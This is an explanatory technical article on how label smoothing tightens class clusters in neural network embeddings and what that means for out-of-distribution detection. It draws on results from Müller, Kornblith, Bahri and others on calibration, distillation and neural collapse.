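# Label smoothing and the contraction of neural network representations, for in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs

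## What label smoothing, embeddings and outlier detection are

Label smoothing changes the targets used to train a neural network to sort inputs into classes. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing takes a small part of that 1, usually a tenth, and spreads it evenly over all the classes, including the correct one. It requires a line or two of code and tends to make a classifier slightly more accurate.

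Label smoothing also changes how the network represents inputs internally. Training examples of the same class form tighter clusters, and new inputs land closer to the training examples. Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reported that these distances shrink more for inputs that resemble the training data than for inputs that don't, which would make the unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. The questions are whether the distances do shrink more for familiar inputs and whether the difference helps detect unfamiliar ones.

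### One image on its way through a classifier

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced label smoothing for a network with 42 layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. The input is a photograph of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or about 268,000 numbers. The first layer slides a 3 × 3 window over the photograph and computes 32 numbers at each stop, which produces a grid of 149 × 149 positions. Later layers shrink the grid to 35 × 35, then 17 × 17, then 8 × 8, while the count of numbers at each position grows from 288 to 768 and then 2048. A pooling step then merges the 64 remaining positions into one, leaving 2048 numbers for the whole photograph.

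Those 2048 numbers are an *embedding*, the vector of activations that an input produces at a given layer. Every layer produces one, and this one comes from the *penultimate layer*, the last layer before the class scores. An embedding is a point in a space with one dimension per number, so the distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their embeddings.

The last layer turns the embedding into one score per class, the *logit*. Each class k has its own weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and its logit for an embedding h is the weighted sum $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which Szegedy and colleagues trained, has 1,000 classes, so each photograph gets 1,000 logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

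$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}}$$

where K is the number of classes. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities come to 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Logits of 15, 12 and 11 give exactly the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. That loss of information matters below.

### The smoothed target

Training compares the probabilities $p_k$ with a target $q_k$ by means of the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, and adjusts the weights to lower it. *Hard labels* are the ordinary targets: $q_k$ is 1 for the correct class y and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing replaces them with

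$$q_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ equals 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and α is the *smoothing strength*. At α = 0 the labels are hard. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each of the nine wrong classes gets 0.01:

(0.91, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)

Szegedy and colleagues offered two other ways to read the formula. In the first, the smoothed target is the distribution of a label obtained by keeping the true label with probability 1 − α and otherwise drawing one uniformly at random from all K classes. In the second, the loss is a weighted sum of the usual cross-entropy, with weight 1 − α, and a term that penalises predictions for deviating from uniform, with weight α.

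Szegedy and colleagues made the change because of the gradient of the loss, which is $p_k - q_k$ for each logit. Under hard labels the gradient at the correct logit is $p_y - 1$, and no finite logit brings that to zero, so training keeps pushing the correct logit up and the others down. They warned that the network may overfit and may become too confident to adapt well. Under smoothed targets with ten classes, training stops pushing the correct logit up once the correct class's probability reaches 0.91, and pushes it down if the probability goes higher.

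Some papers use a second version of the formula. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) and *Bag of Freebies for Training Object Detection Neural Networks* (2019) both credit Szegedy and colleagues with the idea, but give the correct class 1 − ε and each wrong class ε/(K − 1), so the correct class receives none of the redistributed probability. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) shows that a strength of α in the first version equals ε = α(K − 1)/K in the second. The two values are nearly equal when there are many classes, but with two classes ε is half of α.

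| Number of classes | Share spread over all K classes, α = 0.1: correct / each wrong | Share spread over the wrong classes only, ε = 0.1: correct / each wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.91 / 0.01 | 0.90 / 0.0111 |
| 1,000 | 0.9001 / 0.0001 | 0.90 / 0.0001001 |

The two-class row is relevant in practice because one of the classifiers that Bahri and colleagues trained only labels faces as smiling or not smiling. From here on, α means the first version.

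### Where smoothing came from and who uses it now

On ImageNet, Szegedy and colleagues found that smoothing at α = 0.1 lowered the error rate from 23.1% to 22.8%, counting a photograph as an error when its top-scoring class was wrong. Gains of that size are typical for images. When *Bag of Tricks* added smoothing to an already tuned recipe, accuracy rose by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points in three networks. The technique spread beyond images early. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) collected results from speech recognition, where the word error rate on one benchmark dropped from 8.9% to 7.0% or less, and from English–German translation, where the standard quality score rose from 25.3 to 25.8.

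Label smoothing is still routine, usually at a strength of 0.1. *ITNet* (2026) and *SF-Mamba* (2026), which propose new designs for image networks, both use that value to train on ImageNet, and *Rethinking Vision Architectures with Gated Linear Attention and KAN* (2026) includes it in the training recipe shared by all its models. *FEA-SLT* (2026), on sign language translation, calls 0.1 standard practice, and *probly* (2026), on uncertainty in machine learning, fixes the same value for its benchmark. *SNCE* (2026) lists image segmentation and graph learning among the fields that widely use label smoothing.

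Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that label smoothing is so common on ImageNet that some papers use it by default without mentioning it. Anyone who builds an outlier detector on a downloaded classifier may therefore be working with a smoothed network without knowing it. Such a network is also poor evidence about the effects of smoothing, because the 2026 image recipes above combine it with Mixup and CutMix, two methods that blend pairs of training images and also change the labels. Xia and colleagues left both methods out of their experiments for this reason and varied only α between training runs, as a clean test of smoothing requires.

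### Inliers, outliers and the usual test

A standard classifier has no output for "none of these". Its probabilities sum to 1, so a network for handwritten digits assigns all its probability to the ten digits even when the input contains no digit. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to such a network and got an average probability of 91% for the top class.

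An *inlier*, or in-distribution input, is an unseen input from the same distribution as the training data. An *outlier*, or out-of-distribution (OOD) input, comes from a different distribution. In experiments, outliers usually come from another dataset or from classes that the researchers held back from training. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a text classifier on 15 of 20 newsgroup subjects and used the other five as outliers.

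Bahri and colleagues write the usual test as A → B. They train a classifier on the training images of dataset A, then use A's separate test images as inliers and the test images of dataset B as outliers. In SVHN → CelebA, the network learns to read house numbers and the outliers are photographs of faces. The researchers also flip A's test images left to right or upside down and use the flipped copies as outliers. A mirrored shirt looks far more like a shirt than a handwritten Japanese character does, but both count as outliers for a clothing classifier, so each detection result applies to a particular pair of datasets.

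A detector computes an *outlier score* for each input and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers can set the threshold using only inliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) set it so that a high share of inliers, for example 95%, passes.

### Scores by distance and scores by confidence

A *distance score* uses embeddings. The one that matters most here is the *k-NN radius*, the distance from an input's embedding to its k-th nearest training embedding at the same layer. Bahri and colleagues define it, for an embedding x and a set X of training embeddings, as

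$$r_k(x; X) = \inf\{\,r > 0 : |X \cap B(x,r)| \ge k\,\}$$

B(x, r) is the ball of radius r around x, and the score is the smallest r for which the ball holds k training points. With k = 1, this is the distance to the nearest training example. Bahri and colleagues use k = 1 and combine several layers, including the logits. Sun and colleagues use only the penultimate layer, with k = 50 for a dataset of ten classes and k = 200 for one of a hundred, and first rescale every embedding to length 1 so that only its direction matters. Older distance scores summarise each class by its centre and spread and measure how far an input lies from the nearest centre. All of these scores rely on outliers landing far from the training data, which ordinary classifier training does not guarantee.

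A *confidence score* uses the network's outputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the *maximum softmax probability*, which is the probability of the top class. The lower it is, the more likely the input is judged to be out-of-distribution. But an ordinary dog that fits two breeds equally well also gets a low value, because neither breed can get more than 0.5. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) suggested using the *maximum logit* instead, which is the top class's score before softmax. The dog's two logits can both be high, since logits do not have to add up to a fixed total. In the example with three classes, logits of 5, 2 and 1 give the same maximum softmax probability as logits of 15, 12 and 11, but the maximum logits are 5 and 15. The paper found almost no difference between the two scores on ten classes, but the maximum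 logit did much better on 365 kinds of scene, where many classes look alike.

A distance score compares all 2048 numbers of the network's embedding with stored training examples, while a confidence score uses a single output number from the same network and needs no training examples after training. Label smoothing directly sets the target for the output probabilities, but it changes the embeddings only indirectly, because the layers before the output must adapt to that target. Smoothing could therefore improve one kind of detector and damage the other, so the two need to be tested separately.

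### AUROC: counting correctly ordered pairs

Most of the experiments report detection performance as *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier has a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen inlier. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Some papers also report FPR95, the share of outliers wrongly accepted as inliers when the threshold is set to accept 95% of inliers.

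AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The digit classifier gave the noise images an average probability of 91%, but Hendrycks and Gimpel still measured an AUROC of 0.90 on them, because real digits mostly got even higher probabilities.

AUROC depends only on how the distances of inliers and outliers are ordered, so a contraction changes it only by changing that order. Suppose three inliers lie at distances 1, 2 and 4 from their nearest training examples, and three outliers at 3, 5 and 6. The outlier is farther away in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If smoothing halves all six distances, AUROC stays at 0.89. The same holds for any uniform contraction, however strong, when the detector uses distance at one layer. If smoothing halves the inliers' distances but reduces the outliers' by only a quarter, the inliers lie at 0.5, 1 and 2 and the outliers at 2.25,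 3.75 and 4.5. The outlier is then farther away in all nine pairs, and AUROC rises to 1. If smoothing halves only the outliers' distances, the outlier is farther away in just five pairs, and AUROC falls to 0.56.

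## How smoothed targets pull each class into a tight cluster

A training example stops pushing on the logits once the network's probabilities equal the smoothed targets, which are 0.91 and 0.01 with ten classes and α = 0.1. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference of their logits, so a ratio of 91 needs a gap of log 91, or about 4.5. In general, the best gap between the correct logit $z_y$ and any wrong logit $z_j$ is

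$$z_y - z_j = \log\frac{q_y}{q_j} = \log\left(1 + \frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the number of classes and the smoothing strength, so the best gap is the same for every example and every wrong class. With hard labels, the target for a wrong class is 0, so the ratio and the best gap are both infinite.

| Number of classes | Target ratio, correct to wrong, at α = 0.1 | Best logit gap |
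|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 91 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 901 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 9,001 | 9.1 |

Real networks come close to these values. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* measured the gap between the top logit and the average of the rest on ImageNet's validation images, for two versions of a 50-layer network, one trained with smoothing at 0.1 and one with hard labels. With smoothing, the gaps centred on the predicted 9.1 and included fewer extreme values.

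### Why a larger gap stops paying

*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) rewrites the smoothed loss using only the gaps $M_j = z_y - z_j$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{j \neq y} M_j + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-M_j}\Big)$$

The second term is the whole loss under hard labels. It keeps falling as the gaps grow, so a larger gap is always slightly better. Smoothing adds the first term, which rises in proportion to the gaps. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, write the same term as α times the difference between the correct logit and the average logit. With ten classes, α = 0.1 and equal gaps to all nine wrong classes, the two terms add up as follows:

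| Gap | Hard-label loss | Added by smoothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.797 | 0.180 | 0.977 |
| 4.5 | 0.095 | 0.405 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Hard-label networks don't reach infinite gaps in practice. Training stops at some point, and it usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) derives the best gap for an idealised model with such a penalty, of strength λ, and N training examples:

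$$\log\left(\frac{K}{\alpha + \lambda\sqrt{KN}} - K + 1\right)$$

Without the penalty, this is the same gap as before. With hard labels and the penalty, $\lambda\sqrt{KN}$ replaces α, so weight decay alone gives the same best gap as a certain amount of smoothing. Hard-label and smoothed networks therefore differ only in degree, and how much they differ depends on the rest of the training recipe.

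In a ten-class problem, a network might assign the correct class a probability of 0.85 for one training image and 0.97 for another image of the same class, with the remainder spread evenly over the other nine classes. The gaps between the correct class's logit and the others are then 3.9 and 5.7. Training with hard labels increases both gaps, whereas smoothing at 0.1 increases the first and decreases the second, so both approach 4.5.

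Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace this effect from the logits to the embeddings in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*. They study how an attacker might reconstruct a private image from its embedding, which is harder when a class's embeddings look alike. They measure the spread of a class by the mean squared distance of its embeddings from their centre, and calculate how one gradient step changes it. Under hard labels, the spread shrinks more and more slowly as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Under smoothing, the gradient step pulls back an example whose probability has passed the target.

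This pull moves an example towards the class centre if the example lies ahead of the centre, in the direction that raises the correct logit, and away from the centre if it lies behind, so it shrinks the class only in the first case. Liu and colleagues assume the first case, which is plausible for an example predicted with more confidence than the class average, but it doesn't follow from the loss alone.

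### Logits as distances to templates

Müller and colleagues offer a geometric way to see why equal logit gaps would produce clusters. They treat the weight vector $w_k$ of each class as a *template*, a point in the same space as the embedding h. (They absorb the constant $b_k$ into the template by adding a 1 to the end of every embedding.) The squared distance from an embedding to a template is

$$\|h - w_k\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\,w_k \cdot h + \|w_k\|^2$$

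The first term is the same for every class, so it has no effect on the softmax. Müller and colleagues say that the last term, the squared length of the template, is usually constant across classes. What remains is −2 times the logit, so a high logit means a short distance to the template. Subtracting the distance to the correct template from the distance to a wrong one gives

$$\|h - w_j\|^2 - \|h - w_y\|^2 = 2(z_y - z_j)$$

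With ten classes and α = 0.1, the squared distance from an example to each wrong template should exceed its squared distance to the correct one by about 9, which puts the example equally far from all the wrong templates. Since this holds for every example of the class, they should all gather in the same region. Under hard labels, one photograph of a beaver may lie closer to the otter template than to the dolphin template, and a second may lie closer to the dolphin template, as long as both lie much closer to the beaver template.

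The argument holds only if all templates have the same length. If one wrong template has a squared length 3 greater than the rest, an example with equal logit gaps has an excess squared distance of 12 from that template and 9 from the other wrong templates. Its loss is still as low as possible, but it is no longer equally far from the wrong templates.

### What the loss leaves free

Even with equal templates, the loss constrains only part of the embedding, because it depends on logit differences. Moving an embedding by a vector v changes the difference between the logits of classes y and j by $(w_y - w_j) \cdot v$, so the loss doesn't change if v is perpendicular to all the differences between templates. A network with 1,000 classes has at most 999 linearly independent template differences, so a 2,048-dimensional embedding has at least 1,049 independent directions in which examples can spread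 without changing the loss. With ten classes, it has at least 2,039.

In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) analyse linear classifiers, which compute logits directly from fixed inputs. They show that smoothing, like any convex penalty on the logits, makes the logits cluster around a finite target instead of letting the gaps between them grow without limit. With K classes, the targets form the corners of a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle to more dimensions. In one test, they froze the embeddings of an 18-layer image network and trained only the final layer. Because the embeddings in this set-up cannot move, any clustering of the logits comes entirely from the choice of templates, so tightly clustered logits do not prove that the embeddings are tightly clustered.

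In an ordinary network, the earlier layers also train and can move the embeddings. Beck and colleagues call this case the main challenge left for their theory. The scale of the embeddings is also undetermined, because doubling every template and halving every embedding gives the same logits (if the constants $b_k$ stay the same) but halves every distance between embeddings. Researchers have to measure how far the whole embedding tightens toward neural collapse, the limiting state.

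### What the projections show

To visualize the clusters, Müller and colleagues picked three classes, found the plane through their three templates, and projected the penultimate-layer embeddings of examples from those classes onto it. They did this on three datasets, for networks trained with hard labels and networks trained with label smoothing of 0.1. Two of the datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, contain small photographs in ten and a hundred classes, and each plot for these two shows 100 examples per class.

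| Dataset | Network | Classes in the projection | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | airplane, automobile, bird | 86.8% ± 0.2 | 86.7% ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | beaver, dolphin, otter | 72.1% ± 0.3 | 72.7% ± 0.3 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | tench, meerkat, cleaver | 80.9% | 80.9% |

With hard labels, the training examples of each class formed a recognisable but broad cluster. With smoothing, the clusters were much tighter and sat at the corners of an equilateral triangle. This happened in all three networks, including the two in which smoothing did not improve accuracy, so tight clusters alone don't make a classifier more accurate.

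Label smoothing also reduced the scale of the projections. On CIFAR-100, the coordinates reached much higher absolute values under hard labels, as expected from the logit gaps. A smaller scale shortens all distances in proportion and leaves the shape of the data unchanged, while tighter clusters change the shape by shortening distances within a class relative to distances between classes. The two effects are easy to confuse when measuring raw distances.

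Another ImageNet plot showed two similar classes, toy poodle and miniature poodle, along with tench, a fish. With hard labels, the two poodle classes lay close together and spread evenly in all directions, with a continuous range of positions between the poodles and the tench. With smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc. Points at a fixed distance from the tench template form an arc in the plane, so a poodle image that the network cannot firmly assign to either breed can vary in position along the arc while staying the same distance from that template. The two breeds were hard to separate even on the training set, with or without smoothing.

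These pictures are good evidence about the directions they show, but they only show the plane through the templates, and the loss controls directions in that plane. They don't show spread perpendicular to the plane or measure how tight a cluster is.

Müller and colleagues found similar pictures for English–German translation, where the network predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from about 30,000 options. Its embeddings have only 512 dimensions, too few for 30,000 points to all be equally far from one another, so an exact simplex is impossible. The embeddings still tend to cluster. The network got about 20% of the tokens in its training data wrong, so the pictures of the training data also show errors.

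### New examples spread out more than training examples

The loss acts only on training examples. In the CIFAR-100 projection of the smoothed network, one class formed a very tight cluster on the training set, but its validation examples spread from that cluster towards the centre of the triangle. Test inliers spread out like the validation examples, but a distance score compares them with the tight training cluster.

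Beck and colleagues found the same difference in their linear model, where its cause is easier to see. The classifier can bring the training logits together by exploiting chance patterns in the noise of the training examples. New examples have different noise, so their logits scatter. In the extreme case, there are more dimensions than training examples, so the training examples have no component along some directions. In the setting that Beck and colleagues analyse, the weight vector they derive has a part along those directions, which does not affect the training logits but shifts the logits of new examples.

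Müller and colleagues write that the spread of the validation cluster reflects the full range of confidences, and they found that smoothing makes those confidences more accurate. They measured this with the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. They also compared smoothing with temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained network's logits by one number, the temperature.

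| Task | Hard labels | Hard labels with temperature scaling | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 (α = 0.1) |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 (α = 0.1) |

Temperature scaling improved calibration at least as much as label smoothing in every row, and it leaves the embeddings unchanged. Better calibration therefore doesn't require tight clusters, because smaller logits are enough. In translation, however, smoothing raised the standard quality score even though it lowered the probability assigned to the correct tokens, and rescaling the hard-label network's logits could not match that score at any temperature.

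### The loss of similarity between classes

If every example of a class is equally far from all the wrong templates, the logits no longer show which other classes each example resembles. Müller and colleagues demonstrated this loss of information through *distillation*, which trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. A teacher might give a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. The student can learn from the difference that this particular 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. A teacher that perfectly fit smoothed targets at α = 0.1 would give both a probability of 0.01.

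Müller and colleagues trained two teacher networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and distilled each into a student network. The teachers had two layers of 1,200 units, and the students had layers of 800 units.

| Teacher's training | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels and dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
| Smoothing, no dropout | 0.59% | 0.91% |

The better teacher produced the worse student, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing because the two teachers also differed in dropout, which switches off random units during training.

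In a second experiment that avoided that problem, Müller and colleagues distilled ResNet-56 teachers into AlexNet students on CIFAR-10, training the students only on the teachers' outputs. Smoothing improved the teacher's accuracy up to a strength of 0.6. Yet students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained on smoothed labels without a teacher, and sometimes did worse. Students of teachers trained on hard labels beat the students without a teacher at every temperature tried.

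Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the difference between the "airplane" and "dog" logits carries about which of 600 training images was the input. The maximum is log 600, or about 6.4. Late in training the estimate fell to slightly above log 2, or 0.69, which is the value if the difference carries only the image's class. The fall was especially marked with smoothing. The researchers link this loss of information to an earlier finding by Kornblith and colleagues that smoothing makes a network's features less accurate when reused for a new task, because reuse also needs information beyond the class.

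Later work disputes the harm to distillation. In *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021), Shen, Liu and colleagues repeated the projection with a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They saw the same tight clusters, but the centres of the two poodle classes had moved further apart. They argue that a student gains more from this separation than it loses in information about how much a poodle resembles a fish. In their ImageNet test, an 18-layer student reached 71.8% accuracy with a smoothed teacher and 71.4% with a hard-label one, while a 50-layer student reached 77.1% with the smoothed teacher and 76.3% with the hard-label one. They also cite work by Lukasik and colleagues in which smoothed teachers helped when the training labels contained errors.

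Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, attribute the disagreement to temperature. Distillation often divides the teacher's logits by a temperature above 1 to enlarge the small probabilities. With a smoothed teacher, they argue, this mainly enlarges the probabilities of similar classes, so the student's clusters for those classes drift back together and the extra separation disappears. Their students, tested on ImageNet and on a dataset of bird species called CUB, reached the following accuracies:

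| Student and dataset | Temperature | Hard-label teacher | Smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, ImageNet | 1 | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| | 2 | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| | 3 | 69.6% | 66.6% |
| 50 layers, ImageNet | 1 | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| | 2 | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| | 3 | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| 18 layers, CUB | 1 | 80.2% | 80.9% |
| | 2 | 80.8% | 80.4% |
| | 3 | 80.8% | 78.2% |

The explanation fits the results for the 18-layer students well. It fits the 50-layer student poorly, because that student still did slightly better with the smoothed teacher at a temperature of 3. The explanation also fits the MNIST result, because the loss that Müller and colleagues used there is equivalent to using a high temperature. It doesn't fit their CIFAR-10 result, where the smoothed teachers had a temperature of 1 and still gave no benefit. Smoothing can therefore harm distillation, but not in every setting.

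The dispute is about how well the students perform. Shen and colleagues and Chandrasegaran and colleagues both reproduced the tighter clusters and found that some similarity between classes survives. When Chandrasegaran and colleagues averaged a smoothed teacher's outputs over 1,300 training images of standard poodles, the miniature and toy poodle classes still received more probability than unrelated classes. Shen and colleagues measured how much the output probabilities vary within a class. Smoothing lowered this variance in all eight of their ImageNet comparisons, but only from 0.322 to 0.311 in the 50-layer network and by 0.0001 in the 18-layer one.

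## How strong the clustering is, and how far back in the network it reaches

Müller and colleagues project three classes at a time onto a plane. A measure of clustering in the whole embedding has to distinguish tighter classes from a smaller overall scale.

### A ratio that ignores scale

The usual measure, *NC1*, divides the variance within classes by the variance between them. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, uses a simple version:

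$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)}$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings around their own class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance matrix of the class means around the overall mean, and Tr adds up the variances along all dimensions. Suppose embeddings are one-dimensional, and one class has examples at −1.2 and −0.8 while the other has examples at 0.8 and 1.2. The class means are −1 and 1, so the variance between classes is 1. Every example lies 0.2 from its class mean, so the variance within classes is 0.04.

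| Change | Positions | Variance within | Variance between | NC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2, −0.8 and 0.8, 1.2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Halve every coordinate | −0.6, −0.4 and 0.4, 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Halve only the spread within each class | −1.1, −0.9 and 0.9, 1.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

Both changes reduce the distance to the nearest example of the same class from 0.4 to 0.2, so we can distinguish them with NC1 but not with raw distances.

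*Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* uses a more elaborate version, $\frac{1}{K}\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})$, where $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\Sigma_B$. For each direction in which the class means differ, this version divides the within-class variance by the between-class variance. It then adds up the results and divides by the number of classes. Its values aren't comparable with those of the simple version (the unchanged example above would get 0.02). It also leaves out any spread in directions where the class means don't differ, although that spread counts towards a k-NN radius.

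### The same ideal geometry under both losses

*Neural collapse* is a pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020 in networks that continue training after they stop making errors on the training data. The embeddings of each class gather at their mean, so NC1 approaches zero. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths, and the angles between them approach the same value, which is 120° with three classes and about 96° with ten. The templates end up pointing in the same directions as the class means.

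Proofs about neural collapse often use a simplification called the *free-feature model* (known in the literature as the unconstrained feature model). It ignores the images and treats each training example's last-layer embedding as a set of free numbers, as though the earlier layers could produce any embedding. Training then chooses the embeddings, templates and constants that minimise the average loss plus a penalty on their squared sizes. The model cannot be used to predict anything about new inputs, because it has no rule for turning an image into an embedding.

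*Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* reports that Jinxin Zhou, You and colleagues proved in 2022 that hard labels and label smoothing share the same ideal geometry in this model, because every best solution under either loss has the properties of neural collapse. Neither loss has inferior local minima in which training could get stuck.

The paper then derives the best solution exactly, for classes of equal size and embeddings with at least as many dimensions as there are classes. The smoothing strength affects only the overall scale of this solution. The lengths of the embeddings and of the templates are proportional to the square root of the best logit gap, which smoothing reduces. With ten classes and a weight-decay term $\lambda\sqrt{KN}$ of 0.01, for example, the best gap is 6.9 under hard labels and 4.4 at α = 0.1. Smoothing therefore shortens all distances between class means by about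 20%, while distances within a class are zero either way. Under this model, one real network can have tighter classes than another only because the two differ in how close they have come to the best solution.

Smoothing should bring a network close to the ideal sooner. Near a minimum, the loss curves steeply in some directions and gently in others, and the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature is the *condition number*. When this ratio is large, gradient descent tends to converge slowly, because steps short enough for the steep directions make little progress along the gentle ones. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* proves that smoothing gives a smaller condition number than hard labels, both when only the templates vary and when only the embeddings vary. Real training changes both at once and starts far from the minimum, so the theorem only partly explains its speed.

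### Faster and tighter collapse on small images

To test this in real networks, *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* compares hard labels with smoothing at α = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. The networks have 18 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for the other two datasets. They were trained for 800 epochs (passes through the training data) without the usual random changes to the images, conditions that favour collapse.

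On all three datasets, NC1 fell faster with smoothing and ended lower. The class means also came closer to equal spacing, even when the two networks were compared at points in training where they had the same NC1. The alignment between templates and class means was about the same under both losses, but both were much shorter with smoothing.

The templates and class means kept getting shorter as α rose. Collapse was weaker at very small and very large values of α and stayed fairly constant between 0.02 and 0.8, so over much of that range stronger smoothing mostly reduced the scale rather than strengthening collapse. On STL-10, even an α of 0.05 made the embeddings and templates so short that the smoothed network was less well calibrated than the hard-label one. Its calibration was best when its logits were divided by 0.6, which enlarges them.

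Networks trained with hard labels can stop well short of collapse. Rupa trained with cross-entropy for 600 epochs, and the simple version of NC1 never fell below 0.076, although the network classified every training example correctly from epoch 10. At that value, the typical distance from an example to its class mean is still 28% of the typical distance from a class mean to the overall mean. Rupa reached values below 0.01 only after switching to a squared-error loss. Smoothing could therefore tighten clusters much further, even in networks that make no training errors.

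Rupa also tested whether training determines the scale of the embeddings, since the logits alone do not. Rupa multiplied the embeddings by 0.3 or by 3, then resumed training with squared error and weight decay, and the average length returned to the same value both times. Weight decay determines the scale because it penalises pairing very long templates with very short embeddings, or the reverse. The free-feature model can predict a definite length because it has such a penalty too.

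### A modest change on ImageNet

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, measured the clusters on ImageNet. They trained eight 50-layer networks with each of nine loss functions, including hard-label cross-entropy and smoothing at about 0.1. Their index of class separation is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{within}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{total}}}$$

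where $\bar{d}_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between two images of the same class and $\bar{d}_{\text{total}}$ is the average distance between any two images. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the penultimate-layer embeddings, so their lengths don't matter. Complete collapse would give an index of 1.

Smoothing raised the index on the training images from 0.349 to 0.420. In a second type of network, Inception-v3, it rose from 0.356 to 0.441. Kornblith and colleagues also computed the index with Euclidean distances and measured the elaborate version of NC1. The first two rows below show the index converted to $\bar{d}_{\text{within}} / \bar{d}_{\text{total}}$, so a lower number means tighter classes in every row.

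| Measure, 50-layer network on ImageNet | Hard labels | Smoothing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class distance as a share of overall distance, by angle | 0.651 | 0.580 | −11% |
| The same share, with Euclidean distance | 0.663 | 0.634 | −4% |
| NC1, elaborate version | 21.2 | 9.0 | −57% |

The networks are the same in each row, so whether the tightening looks slight or dramatic depends on the measure. NC1 probably falls so far because it divides by the between-class variance along each direction. In directions where the class means hardly differ, that variance is tiny, and a small increase in it lowers NC1 a great deal. The class means became more evenly spaced, with the standard deviation of the cosines between them falling from 0.119 to 0.096. The fall in NC1 therefore seems to reflect both tighter classes and more evenly spaced class means.

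The first two rows are more relevant to outlier detection because a k-NN radius is a Euclidean distance, and it depends only on angles when the detector first rescales every embedding to length 1, as Sun and colleagues' does. By either measure, these ImageNet classes are far from collapse. However, both measures are averages over all pairs, and the distance to the nearest neighbour could change by more or less than the average.

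Of the eight alternatives to hard-label cross-entropy, smoothing separated the classes least. Dropout before the final layer gave a class-separation index of 0.461, a stronger weight penalty on the final layer gave 0.572, and squared error gave 0.845. With hard labels, the index peaked at epoch 32 and then declined, whereas with the other losses, the index on the training set was highest at the end of training. The gap between hard labels and the other losses therefore depends partly on when training stops.

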